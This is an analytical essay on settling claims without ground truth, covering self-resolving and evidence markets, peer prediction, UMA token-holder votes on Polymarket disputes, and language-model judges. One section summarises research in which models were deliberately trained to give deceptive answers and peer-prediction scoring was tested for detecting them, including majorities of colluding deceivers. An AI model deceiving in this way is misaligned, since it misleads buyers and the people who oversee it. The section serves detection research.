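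The flat fee covers participants who have too few people after them, and the random ending prevents them from knowing this. If a buyer wants about 20 scored reports and *k* is six, she can set *α* to 1/26. Roughly one market in five will then end within the first six reports, and everyone in those markets will get the flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium of this market. The proof requires a common prior and conditionally independent signals, much like the earlier result for ordinary markets. Traders who share a mistake lose money when an ordinary market settles, but in this market they earn money for it if the last participant shares it too.

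Copies of one model would badly violate the independence condition. Begin and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.70 between copies of Llama, and at that level six later reports are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. They would do little to outweigh a lie and would not correct a misconception that all the copies share.

The common prior matters just as much. Suppose a participant has good evidence for a claim but knows that later participants start from different assumptions and will end near 0.1 whatever she reports. She then profits most by reporting 0.1.

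Everyone reporting the same number regardless of the evidence is also an equilibrium. Srinivasan and colleagues make it unattractive, because a participant who repeats the previous report earns nothing. But the first participant still has a reason to start such a convention. If everyone expects the market to sit at 0.99, whoever moves it there from 0.5 earns 0.64, while an honest first reviewer with 80 per cent accuracy expects to earn 0.19. An equilibrium in which everyone reverses their reports also remains.

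### Whether the price has an anchor

A common criticism of self-resolving markets is that nothing ties the price to the facts. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) discusses this criticism for a simpler design, in which the market settles on its own closing price at a time that traders don't know in advance. In an ordinary market, an informed trader can ignore the crowd because the outcome will eventually prove her right, and she earns more the further the crowd is from the truth. In the self-resolving version, the crowd may never correct itself, so she has to bet on where it will end up, even if she knows it is wrong.

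John Maynard Keynes made a similar complaint about the stock market in 1936. He compared it to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers pick. Each reader tries to guess what the others expect most readers to choose, instead of choosing the faces they find prettiest.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams reply with what they call the face value hypothesis. To predict each other, traders need something that all of them will notice, and the only obvious candidate is the question itself. So they will take the question at face value and bet on what they think is true. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams also point out that stock prices usually respond to a company's prospects even though no final event reveals what a share was worth. This comparison favors their case, because share prices are partly tied to outside facts: shares pay dividends, and other companies sometimes buy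 the whole firm.

They tested the hypothesis by running pairs of markets that differed only in how they settled. Trading was very similar in both kinds, but they had only six participants and call the study too small for statistical conclusions. In a later comparison, *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that such markets could match ordinary ones in accuracy.

The hypothesis seems most plausible for strangers who answer a clear question and have no stake in the answer. It is less plausible for copies of one language model, which share much more than the question.

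A seller also has a stake in making her claim look true. In a market that settles on its closing price, she can push the price up, and other traders have no reliable reward for pushing it back. The design by Srinivasan and colleagues is harder to manipulate because the market ends at random. A blog post about it, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), estimates that if *M* of *N* traders are manipulators, the chance that one of them makes the last report is *M*/*N*. With two manipulators among 26 traders, that is 8 per cent. The real risk is probably higher, because honest traders who report later may believe a manipulator's report, and a seller who can open accounts cheaply can increase *M*.

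The criticism therefore applies fully to markets that settle on their own closing price and to plain payments for agreement. It applies to Srinivasan and colleagues' market if participants expect later ones to follow a convention or to have no new evidence. If they expect later participants to have independent evidence, that evidence anchors the market. The truth serum and correlated agreement make constant answers unprofitable, but they can still pay for answers that reflect a shared misconception. Even a small chance that an outside check will settle the claim gives an informed participant some reason to disagree with the crowd.

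### Settling on submitted evidence

A market could settle on evidence that participants submit rather than on opinions. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, June 2026) proposes this for questions such as which of several language models is best at a task. In its main example, each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. Participants can bet, submit questions, or both.

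The market ends once it has collected a set number of questions, *K*. A model that answers a share *θ* of the questions correctly wins with a probability proportional to e^(*θ*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 60, A wins 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1.

Settling by lottery, even when A has the higher score, limits what any one participant can gain by hiding evidence. If the higher score always won, someone who had bet on B could withhold a few questions that A gets right and tip the result. Hossain and colleagues prove that a participant who holds *n* of the *K* questions can shift the models' chances of winning by a total of at most *n*/(*TK*), whatever evidence arrives later. With two models, each one's chance changes by at most half of that.

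This protection makes the settlement much less informative. The temperature must be at least 2 to stop someone with ten of the 100 questions from moving either model's chance of winning by more than 2.5 percentage points, and A then wins only 51 per cent of the time. The buyer would learn almost nothing from a price near 50 cents. Hossain and colleagues answer that she can ignore the price and read the scores, since the market will have given her all 100 questions.

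The market pays participants for evidence by lowering the scale factor in Hanson's rule as the quality of the collected evidence rises. Suppose a set of questions lowers the factor from 100 to 90 dollars while the price is 0.5. A participant who submits the questions and leaves the price alone earns 6.93 dollars whichever model wins. At a price of 0.95, the same evidence earns about 2 dollars on average, so evidence earns the most when the outcome is most uncertain. The sponsor's loss is still capped, here at 69 dollars. If the temperature is high enough, nobody can gain more than a small chosen amount by hiding evidence or misreporting a belief.

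The proofs cover participants who withhold evidence, but not those who tamper with it. They assume that some procedure gives no credit to questions that are wrong, irrelevant or repeated. Hossain and colleagues use a language model for this, let anyone challenge its decisions by putting up money, and concede that the model remains a central point of failure.

They considered peer prediction for this but rejected it because the people checking the evidence may also be trading. A trader who has bet on A would approve only questions that favour A. Someone who plans to bet later might reject everything, since each accepted piece of evidence reduces what is left to earn.

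Honest evidence can also give a misleading result. Suppose B answers 90 per cent of one narrow kind of question correctly, against A's 50 per cent, and a supporter of B writes 40 such questions. If the other 60 are ordinary ones, A gets 62 of the 100 right and B gets 72, and at a temperature of 0.1 A's chance of winning falls from 73 to 27 per cent. Every question is correct and relevant, and the supporter has withheld nothing. The theory assumes that participants already have their evidence, so it doesn't cover people who choose what evidence to produce.

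Evidence markets also depend on each piece of evidence clearly supporting or refuting each answer. A model's answer to a test question is either right or wrong, but a study of employment in two neighbouring regions is much harder to classify as supporting or refuting the claim that a policy lowered unemployment. Someone would have to make that judgement for every study.

### Experiments with people

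The theory assumes that participants understand how their reports affect their pay. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for eliciting beliefs without ground truth and concluded that the evidence for them is sparse and weak. Most are too complicated to explain to participants, who are unlikely to respond to incentives they don't understand.

In a well-known 2014 experiment, Alice Gao and three colleagues had people play a repeated online game in which each player received private information and earned money under a peer-prediction rule. Players learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, even in some versions where the researchers had made such coordination less attractive. When pay didn't depend on other players' reports, most people were consistently truthful.

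These players could report honestly without effort, so flat pay had an advantage it wouldn't have in a market where someone must spend a week reading a proof. But the experiment shows that people can find the uninformative equilibrium through practice, and AI systems that submit thousands of reports and learn from their payments would get much more practice.

Simpler methods have done better. Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2021, divides forecasters into groups and pays each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's median. A group's median usually has less random error than a single forecast, so it is a better stand-in for the truth. Colluding across groups is also harder than colluding in pairs.

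Karger's team tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who each completed ten forecasting tasks. Some received no reward for accuracy, some earned money for being close to the truth, and some earned money for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. Those paid to predict the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy. A second study used reciprocal scoring to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, a question whose answer nobody can check directly.

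In the first study, participants tried to match the predictions of superforecasters, whose own pay depended on the true outcomes, although the participants didn't know this. They probably assumed that such experts would be close to the truth, so trying to match them was much the same as trying to be right. The result supports using a small group of trusted experts as a reference. It is weaker evidence about what happens when every group is guessing about every other, because the study didn't test two ordinary groups predicting each other.

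Related methods score each person against an average or median of everyone's reports, with mixed results. Lehmann describes a 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues in which such a rule improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as scoring against the actual outcomes. In an earlier study of Australian box office revenues, people paid for being close to the median did better than random guessing. The same people were much more accurate on other questions where their pay depended on the truth, but those questions may have been easier.

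### Peer prediction for language models

A payment rule can affect a language model that doesn't understand it, because a developer can train the model directly on the payments. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (January 2026) tried this in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, using models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters.

Several models answer a question in their own words. A separate, often much smaller model, which the study calls the expert, then estimates how likely another participant's answer is, with and without having read the first one. The score for answer *A* is

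ln Pr(*B* given *A*) − ln Pr(*B*)

added up over the other participants' answers *B*. If reading *A* raises the estimated probability of *B* from one in a million to one in a thousand, *A* earns 6.9. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help predict other people's answers, including their mistakes, while a less informed person can't do the same in return.

In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in subjects from mathematics to law, and the training did not use the correct answers. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on verdicts from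 a language model judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The method also detected deception in models far larger than the expert. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of a judge, the judge's scores identified honest models less well than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold, and generally worked better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

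The pattern is less regular in individual pairings. The researchers ran honest and deceptive copies of the same model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher:

| Expert | Participants | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 500 million | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 81% |
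| Mistral, 7 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | 53% |

The choice of expert mattered even more for predicting whether an answer was correct. With a 500-million-parameter expert, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, so a buyer using that expert would have tended to pay more for wrong answers. The correlation for a 7-billion-parameter judge was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but it requires the buyer to have some ground truth.

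Average scores tracked accuracy closely in biology (a correlation of 0.82) and mathematics (0.80), but not in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy (−0.56). The researchers suspect that models start from more similar assumptions in scientific subjects. Shared misconceptions might also explain the general knowledge result, since a popular mistake in one answer helps predict the same mistake in another, but the study doesn't test this.

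The theoretical guarantee covers one participant who deceives alone, and requires either a common prior or large and varied pools of participants and experts. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when there was one deceiver, but deceptive answers scored higher when there were two or three. A 360-million-parameter expert resisted deception better, and even when there were three deceivers, a deceiver would usually have scored higher by answering honestly. In a market where anyone can enter many copies of a model, a seller could supply the deceptive majority herself.

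## Settlement by token-holder vote

If every account has one vote, a seller with enough copies of a model can outvote everyone else. Some blockchain systems therefore give one vote to each token, a unit of cryptocurrency that voters have to buy, so a majority costs money. The majority's answer settles the claim, and voters who chose it earn a reward, which may be taken from the minority's tokens. Nobody checks the answer against the facts, so voters can still settle on answers that carry no information about the claim, as they can under other schemes that pay for agreement. Polymarket sends its disputed bets to a vote like this, often with millions of dollars at stake.

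### Why voters might choose the truth

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed this kind of vote in *SchellingCoin* (2014). In his example, two prisoners in separate rooms have the same list of eight numbers, and the guards will free them if they pick the same one. Choosing at random, they would succeed one time in eight, but one of the numbers is 100,000, and most people pick it because it stands out. Such an answer is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

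Buterin argues that the truth is the strongest Schelling point, because honest voters will agree without communicating, while liars have to coordinate on a particular lie. His main example is a vote on the dollar price of ether, Ethereum's currency. Each user first submits a cryptographic fingerprint of an answer and reveals the answer later, so nobody can copy another user's answer. The system then sorts the answers and pays everyone whose answer falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

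Voters will settle on the truth only if they can find it cheaply. Suppose a voter would lose $500 for being in the minority, and the claim is one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, which takes $4,000 of a specialist's time to check. No voter would pay for that check. Voters would instead go by whatever the others can see in five minutes, such as the seller's reputation. A vote is therefore better suited to claims that anyone can look up but no program can settle.

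Buterin also expected voters with a stake in the answer to cause problems. If many of them hold contracts that depend on the price of ether, each may misreport the price slightly while staying close enough to the middle to be paid. Defining the price very precisely, or rounding it, mostly prevents this. Voters with a large share of the votes are more dangerous, since anyone with over half can dictate the answer, and someone with 49 per cent could announce a false one and expect others to follow for fear of being in the minority.

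### The P + epsilon bribe

A briber may not need to hold any votes. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that costs the briber nothing if it succeeds. *P* is the reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Suppose a claim is false and *P* is ten dollars. The briber promises eleven dollars to everyone who votes "true", payable only if the majority votes "false". A voter then faces these payments:

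| Her vote | Most others vote "false" | Most others vote "true" |
|---|---|---|
| "False" | $10 | $0 |
| "True", without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| "True", with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe, voting "true" pays more however the others vote, even for a voter who is sure the bribe will fail. If everyone reasons this way, "true" wins and the briber owes nothing. She only has to convince voters that she could pay. With 1,001 voters, at most 500 can vote "true" and still lose, so locking 5,500 dollars in a smart contract would be enough.

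Deposits make the bribe harder to finance. If minority voters also forfeit 200 dollars each, the briber has to promise more than 210 dollars a vote and lock up about 105,500. A successful bribe still costs nothing. Buterin considers two other defences:

- Voters in the next round could decide who was right in this one, so the briber would have to corrupt every later round as well. But if she actually pays for one distant round, voters in all the earlier rounds have a reason to go along with her.
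- Honest voters could split 51 to 49, so that the truth wins and the 49 per cent collect the bribe. But each of the 51 would earn more by switching, and once they do, the lie wins.

He nevertheless thinks such votes may work in practice, because enough people are honest for their own reasons that a briber can't be sure of winning. Bitcoin has a similar weakness in theory and has survived it.

A false ruling could also lower the token's price, which hurts every holder. The risk of that loss does little to stop a small voter from taking a bribe, since her vote hardly affects the result. Someone who owns a tenth of the tokens has more reason to refuse one.

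### How Polymarket settles a dispute

UMA, which settles Polymarket's bets, is known as an optimistic oracle because it holds a vote only as a last resort. Polymarket's documentation, as of late November 2026, describes the procedure:

1. A proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically 750 dollars.
2. Anyone then has two hours to dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the contract settles, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
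3. If someone disputes it, a second proposal starts another round.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, people submit evidence for 24 to 48 hours on Discord, a chat service.
5. UMA token holders then vote for about 48 hours.

A dispute takes four to six days. Kota explains that voters commit to their answers before revealing them, and that those on the losing side forfeit part of their tokens to the winners. Polymarket can also publish a clarification of the contract's rules during trading. Voters are supposed to take it into account, though it may not change the basic intent of the question.

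According to the documentation, anyone can make a proposal, but in August 2025 UMA's holders voted to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to approved parties. The initial list of 37 proposers included employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the foundation behind UMA, as well as users with more than 20 proposals and over 95 per cent accuracy, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). Inexperienced proposers had often acted too early and delayed settlement by days. Anyone could still dispute a proposal.

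The bond alone is too small to deter a false proposal on a large contract. A proposer who would gain 50,000 dollars from a false settlement can expect to profit if the chance that nobody objects is above 1.5 per cent. Large contracts are safe mainly because the people who would lose money watch for false proposals.

Small contracts have weaker protection. A trader with 500 dollars at stake gains on average from risking a 750-dollar bond only if her chance of winning the dispute is above 60 per cent. With 200,000 dollars at stake, she gains on average even if her chance is only 0.4 per cent. Bonds of this size therefore discourage some justified disputes over small sums but almost no hopeless disputes over large ones.

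### What it would cost to corrupt a vote

*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) gives the basic security condition that voters must lose more by lying than they gain. UMA is designed to meet this condition by making a controlling share of its tokens cost more than any profit from a false ruling.

All UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million in May 2026, according to Devor's Barron's article *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (2026). A token cost about 51 cents, 98 per cent less than at its peak in 2021. According to a 2025 survey of blockchain prediction markets, also titled *SoK*, 65 per cent of the votes is enough to pass a ruling.

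At the quoted price, 65 per cent of all tokens would cost 30 million dollars, though buying so many would push the price up. If holders of only a third of the tokens voted and the attacker bought from those holders, she would need about 10 million dollars' worth. She could sell the tokens afterwards, so if their price had fallen by half, the attack would cost her 5 million dollars rather than 10 million.

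To gain that much, she might buy 10 million contracts at an average of 20 cents and force them to pay a dollar each, for a profit of 8 million dollars. Most contracts are too thinly traded for this, but some aren't. By mid-June 2026, traders had wagered over 345 million dollars on a peace deal between the United States and Iran, according to the Daily Tribune's *Crypto bettors divided over U.S.-Iran peace agreement* (2026). That total overstates what an attacker could win, because it can include the same contract each time it changes hands. But an attacker can use the same tokens to decide several disputes. Devor counted 354 votes on Polymarket contracts in March 2026, or about 23 every two days.

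Bribing voters could be far cheaper than buying their tokens. Suppose voters in the minority forfeit 1 per cent of their stakes to the majority. An attacker offering a P + epsilon bribe to the owners of those 10 million dollars' worth of tokens would have to cover their penalty and their lost share of other voters' penalties. This would cost her roughly 300,000 dollars at most, and she would owe it only if her side lost the vote.

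If a few large holders cooperate, an attack may not require buying tokens or bribing voters. The survey found that five wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of UMA's votes and thirteen controlled over 65 per cent. It also describes a risk that each successful attack lowers the token's price and makes the next one cheaper. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) adds that low turnout gives a small group more influence.

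An attacker who won a vote might also not get paid, because Polymarket has occasionally overruled UMA. After one vote that it considered wrong, it refunded traders. The risk of being overruled may protect the largest contracts more than the token's value does, but this protection depends on the company that the vote was meant to replace.

### Voters with bets on the outcome

Nothing prevents UMA's voters from betting on the contracts they judge. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of Polymarket and blockchain data covering the previous year. The newspaper linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes.

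Devor found conflicts of interest much more often. Barron's drew a random sample of 50 contracts that UMA had settled by vote during a four-month period and used an AI coding tool to search the blockchain records. In 36 of the 50 contracts, at least one voter had an active bet, and in every case the vote matched the bet.

Chance can't explain the gap between one in five and 72 per cent, since finding 72 per cent in a sample of 50 would put the true share between about 58 and 83 per cent. The newspapers covered different periods and may have linked voters to accounts in different ways. The Journal's count is also a minimum, because most voters are anonymous and someone can vote from one wallet and bet from another.

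Neither study shows that bets changed a ruling. Someone who sincerely thinks the answer is "yes" may bet on "yes" and vote for it. Trading also continues during the vote, so a voter can decide how to vote and then buy contracts on the side she expects to win. That gives her an unfair advantage over other traders but doesn't necessarily make the ruling false. Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not affected the outcomes. Recounting each ruling without the conflicted votes would test his claim, although it would miss any influence those voters had on others.

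Public statements can strongly influence token-holder votes. One Polymarket contract was on whether Donald Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation that month. On 29 March the price of "yes" reached 96.5 cents, apparently because someone with about a tenth of the votes had announced on Discord that they would vote "yes". Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the contract settled as "no". Revealing votes late does little good if large holders announce theirs early, and in this case Polymarket's statement seems to have been the strongest Schelling point.

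The committee, which votes on behalf of UMA holders who pool their tokens, accounted for 8 per cent of the votes in recent disputes. In April it dismissed a member known online as Scout over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denied. Scout defended betting while voting, telling the Journal that voters without a bet spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, while a bettor has a reason to research it properly. He may be right about the effort, but a bettor's research is useful mainly for finding arguments for one side.

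Risk Labs told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket told Barron's that penalties discourage false votes whatever bets a voter holds. This is largely true for a small voter, whose vote is unlikely to decide whether her bet pays. But a voter with a tenth of the tokens and a large bet could find the penalty worth paying.

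Polymarket also points out that only about 0.2 per cent of its contracts reach a vote. But the company opens 288 five-minute Bitcoin contracts a day, none of which needs a vote. If its total includes these, the figure is a poor guide to how often contracts that depend on the meaning of a word go to a vote. Disputes are also increasing. Betmoar, a trading service for Polymarket users, had counted more than 1,150 in 2026 by the time of the Journal's article, more than in the whole of 2025.

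### A sale disclosed a day late

Traders who lose a disputed bet often call the vote corrupt when the contract was ambiguous. A buyer could tell a corrupt vote from an ambiguous contract by showing the contract and the public evidence to 20 people with no money at stake. The voters are probably to blame if the vote goes against an answer that 19 of the 20 gave. If the readers split 11 to 9, many people would feel cheated even by an honest vote.

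One disputed contract was on whether Strategy, a large Bitcoin holder formerly called MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only on 1 June, as The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reports. Traders twice disputed a proposal to resolve the contract as "no", which sent it to a vote.

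The dispute was over whether the sale also had to become public by the end of May. Nobody doubted that the sale had happened, and similar contracts with deadlines on 30 June and 31 December settled as "yes" without a dispute. Polymarket told voters that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." Frances reports in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet* that Polymarket added this note after the conflict had begun, and that several traders accused it of unfairly changing the rules. One of them had bet 19,610 dollars at about 11 cents and stood to collect roughly 200,000 dollars.

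Token holders voted "no", according to a Turkish news report, *Trump'ın tek bir cümlesi Polymarket'teki 120 milyon dolarlık pazarı karıştırdı*. Some analysts blamed large token holders, but the voters followed the company's instructions, so the ruling is weak evidence of corruption. The ambiguity caused most of the harm, and one sentence about disclosure, written before trading began, would have prevented it.

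### A "permanent" peace deal

The Iran contract defined its terms more carefully. According to the wording copied in Manifold's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by June 30?*, an agreement counted if it explicitly indicated that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease. Explicitly temporary agreements did not count.

In mid-June the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding. Traders who bet on "yes" pointed to official statements about an "immediate and permanent termination of military operations". Those who bet on "no" replied that the memorandum reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days and left Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions for later talks. Nobody had formally signed it by the main contract's 15 June deadline. On 17 June Trump said that he would resume bombing if he didn't like how things went.

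Over 99 per cent of the voting power had backed "yes" by that day, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* reports that the contract settled as "yes". By then traders had bet nearly 480 million dollars on the question across all its deadlines.

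Losing bettors complained about the voters, and one calculated that seven large holders among the 565 voters controlled more than half the votes. An analysis also found three wallets that had bet on "yes" and voted for it. Those wallets probably didn't decide the result, because "yes" would have passed even if they had switched to "no", unless together they held about a third of the votes.

But a 99 per cent majority doesn't show that the answer was clear either. A voter who privately preferred "no" but expected "yes" to win would save her tokens by voting "yes", and the count doesn't show how many did this. Disinterested readers might well have disagreed, since a ceasefire can be described as permanent while the treaty that would make it permanent is still being negotiated. The known facts fit an ambiguous contract better than a bought vote, though they don't rule out coordination among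 the seven large holders.

The settlement of a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to Trump's mineral deal before April 2025 looks more like a failure of the vote itself. The survey of blockchain prediction markets cites it as an example of how voters may be afraid to choose the truth once large holders have visibly backed a false answer.

### Settlement by the exchange

Kalshi makes the final decision on how all its contracts settle. It told Barron's that it avoids disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible event, but their wording has led to disputes too. One contract was on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the February 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, where she danced and mouthed the words of a song. Under Kalshi's rules, singing and dancing counted as performing, but dancing in the background didn't. Kalshi couldn't tell whether she was singing, so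 it settled the contract at the last traded prices, 26 cents for "yes" and 74 cents for "no". A trader who had bet on "yes" complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator of such contracts, and sought about $3,700, according to X107.5's *Cardi B Halftime Show Appearance Sparks Legal Battle Over Prediction Settlements* (2026).

A vote between "yes" and "no" hides the fact that a contract had no clear answer. Settling at the last price makes this visible, but it also gives traders a reason to push the price just before trading stops, as in any market that settles on its own closing price. An exchange could reduce this incentive by using the average price over the days before the dispute arose.

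A company can be as wrong or as biased as a crowd of token holders, and its decisions are harder for outsiders to inspect than votes on a public blockchain. But customers know whom to sue, and a regulator can punish it. Polymarket used its own staff to resolve disputes until early 2022, when it settled with the same regulator. The Journal reports that handing disputes to scattered token holders supported Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform beyond the reach of American rules. Polymarket's newer American platform doesn't use token-holder votes.

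Other designs avoid a vote by restricting what traders can bet on. Hyperliquid, a blockchain exchange, launched contracts in May 2026 that its network settles with automated newsfeed software, using a source named in advance. Polymarket's short-term cryptocurrency contracts work in a similar way, but traders still have an incentive to cheat. Before Polymarket introduced averaged prices in August, researchers had identified 821 accounts that made 8.2 million dollars in settlement periods with signs of manipulation, according to Assodigitale's *Polymarket introduce prezzi mediati per i mercati crypto a breve termine*. The researchers didn't prove that the account holders had moved the Bitcoin price themselves.

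In October 2026 Polymarket began testing software that can take settlements from UMA, Chainlink or other sources, and it planned to use the software for new contracts from 2 November, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). The software would make it easier to replace the token vote, but at the end of November disputes over worded contracts still went to UMA's voters, according to the company's documentation.

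## Settlement by language model

A language model can read a contract's wording, search the news and return a verdict within minutes, and it has no bet on the outcome. This makes it an obvious candidate to replace token holders on questions such as whether a peace deal is permanent. In tests since early 2025, models have settled most clear questions correctly. But different models tend to get the same questions wrong, so adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

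### From contract to verdict

A model first needs the contract's current rules, which may differ from the rules at listing. A model working from the original text would miss any later clarifications. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,549 clarifications issued by the creators of Polymarket contracts. Most came after the contract's settlement request was created but before anyone proposed an answer.

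A language model can also misread the text it has. One question in Kota's test of Kalshi contracts was whether the word "Star" appears on a Taylor Swift album. The rules showed that this meant the lyrics, but one model took Star to be a performer and answered "no".

The next step is to collect evidence, usually with a web search. When Kota's system looked into whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live*, it found ten articles about the season's hosts, none of which mentioned him. All three models answered "no", although the correct answer was "yes". Such errors are hard to notice because the evidence looks complete.

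The model then has to judge what the evidence implies. When the question was whether the S&P 500 share index had passed 6,699.99, the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models treated the lack of any report that the index had passed that level as a sign that it hadn't, but it had.

Finally, the model gives a confidence level, and a rule determines whether the claim is settled or escalated to a person. This confidence level is unreliable when the search has missed something, since a model that reads ten lists of hosts may have no evidence that the lists are out of date. Kota's models also had to answer "yes" or "no", with no option for insufficient evidence.

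### The test on 1,189 Kalshi questions

For each question, Kota gave three models the same set of up to ten sources, published no later than a day after the contract's settlement date. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model, which Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the description of the method and GPT-4o in the results. None was among the strongest available when the study appeared in May 2026. A judge that always said "no" would have been right on 59 per cent of the questions.

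| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| Majority vote of the three | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Discussion, then a vote | 76.11% |

The weighted vote was right on only 12 more questions than DeepSeek alone. Kota calls this improvement significant but reports no test of it.

The subject of the question made a much larger difference. The weighted vote was right on 93 per cent of sports questions and 91 per cent of election questions, but only 79 per cent on politics, 66 per cent on cryptocurrency and 58 per cent on companies. The cryptocurrency result is probably due more to the search than to the models, because a web search returns commentary and prices from neighbouring dates, whereas an exchange can supply Bitcoin's price at a given minute.

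In the version with discussion, each model answered, read the other two models' reasoning and could then change its answer. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Kota blames the low score on confidently wrong models that persuaded correct ones to switch. This did happen, but a net loss of two correct answers can't explain the drop.

Their accuracy must therefore have been about 76 per cent before the discussion began, although the same models had scored 81 to 82 per cent in the other test. One difference is that the first-round prompt included the instruction to decide "based only on the evidence provided", which may have made the models answer "no" whenever explicit confirmation was missing. The discussion didn't improve accuracy, but this experiment is only weak evidence that discussion reduces it. The experiment also didn't test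 debate as described earlier, because nobody assigned the models opposing sides.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2 per cent of claims and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4 per cent, so a majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If the judges always err on the same claims, the vote is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge.

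The last column below, calculated from Kota's results, shows that the three real models were much closer to the identical judges.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors | Kota's three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 80% | 72.7% |
| Two right, one wrong | 38.4% | 0% | 10.3% |
| One right, two wrong | 9.6% | 0% | 7.5% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 20% | 9.6% |
| Majority right | 89.6% | 80% | 82.9% |

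With independent errors, a vote among models of this accuracy would have been right about 91 per cent of the time.

A vote can improve on its members only when they disagree. Its advantage over the average judge is a third of the gap between the second and third rows. That advantage is 9.6 points for the independent judges and 0.9 points for Kota's models. When Kota's models split, the majority was right on 122 questions and wrong on 89. A buyer considering three judges could run them on a few hundred settled claims and count how often the majority is right and wrong when they split.

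The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 for the OpenAI model and Llama to 0.69 for DeepSeek and Llama. Some of this correlation comes from the study's design, since a missing article misled all three models at once. Running a separate search for each model might reduce it.

But the models also reached the same wrong answers from evidence they did have. One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion. All three models identified this but still answered "no", because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

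Using more capable models as judges won't necessarily make their disagreements more useful. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them.

### Which claims to send to a person

Agreement between judges is useful even when a vote adds little, because it helps to identify the claims that a person should check. Kota divided the questions by whether the three models agreed and by whether their average confidence was above or below its median of 0.91:

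| Verdicts | Average confidence | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | High | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous | Low | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split | High | 46 | 56.52% |
| Split | Low | 165 | 58.18% |

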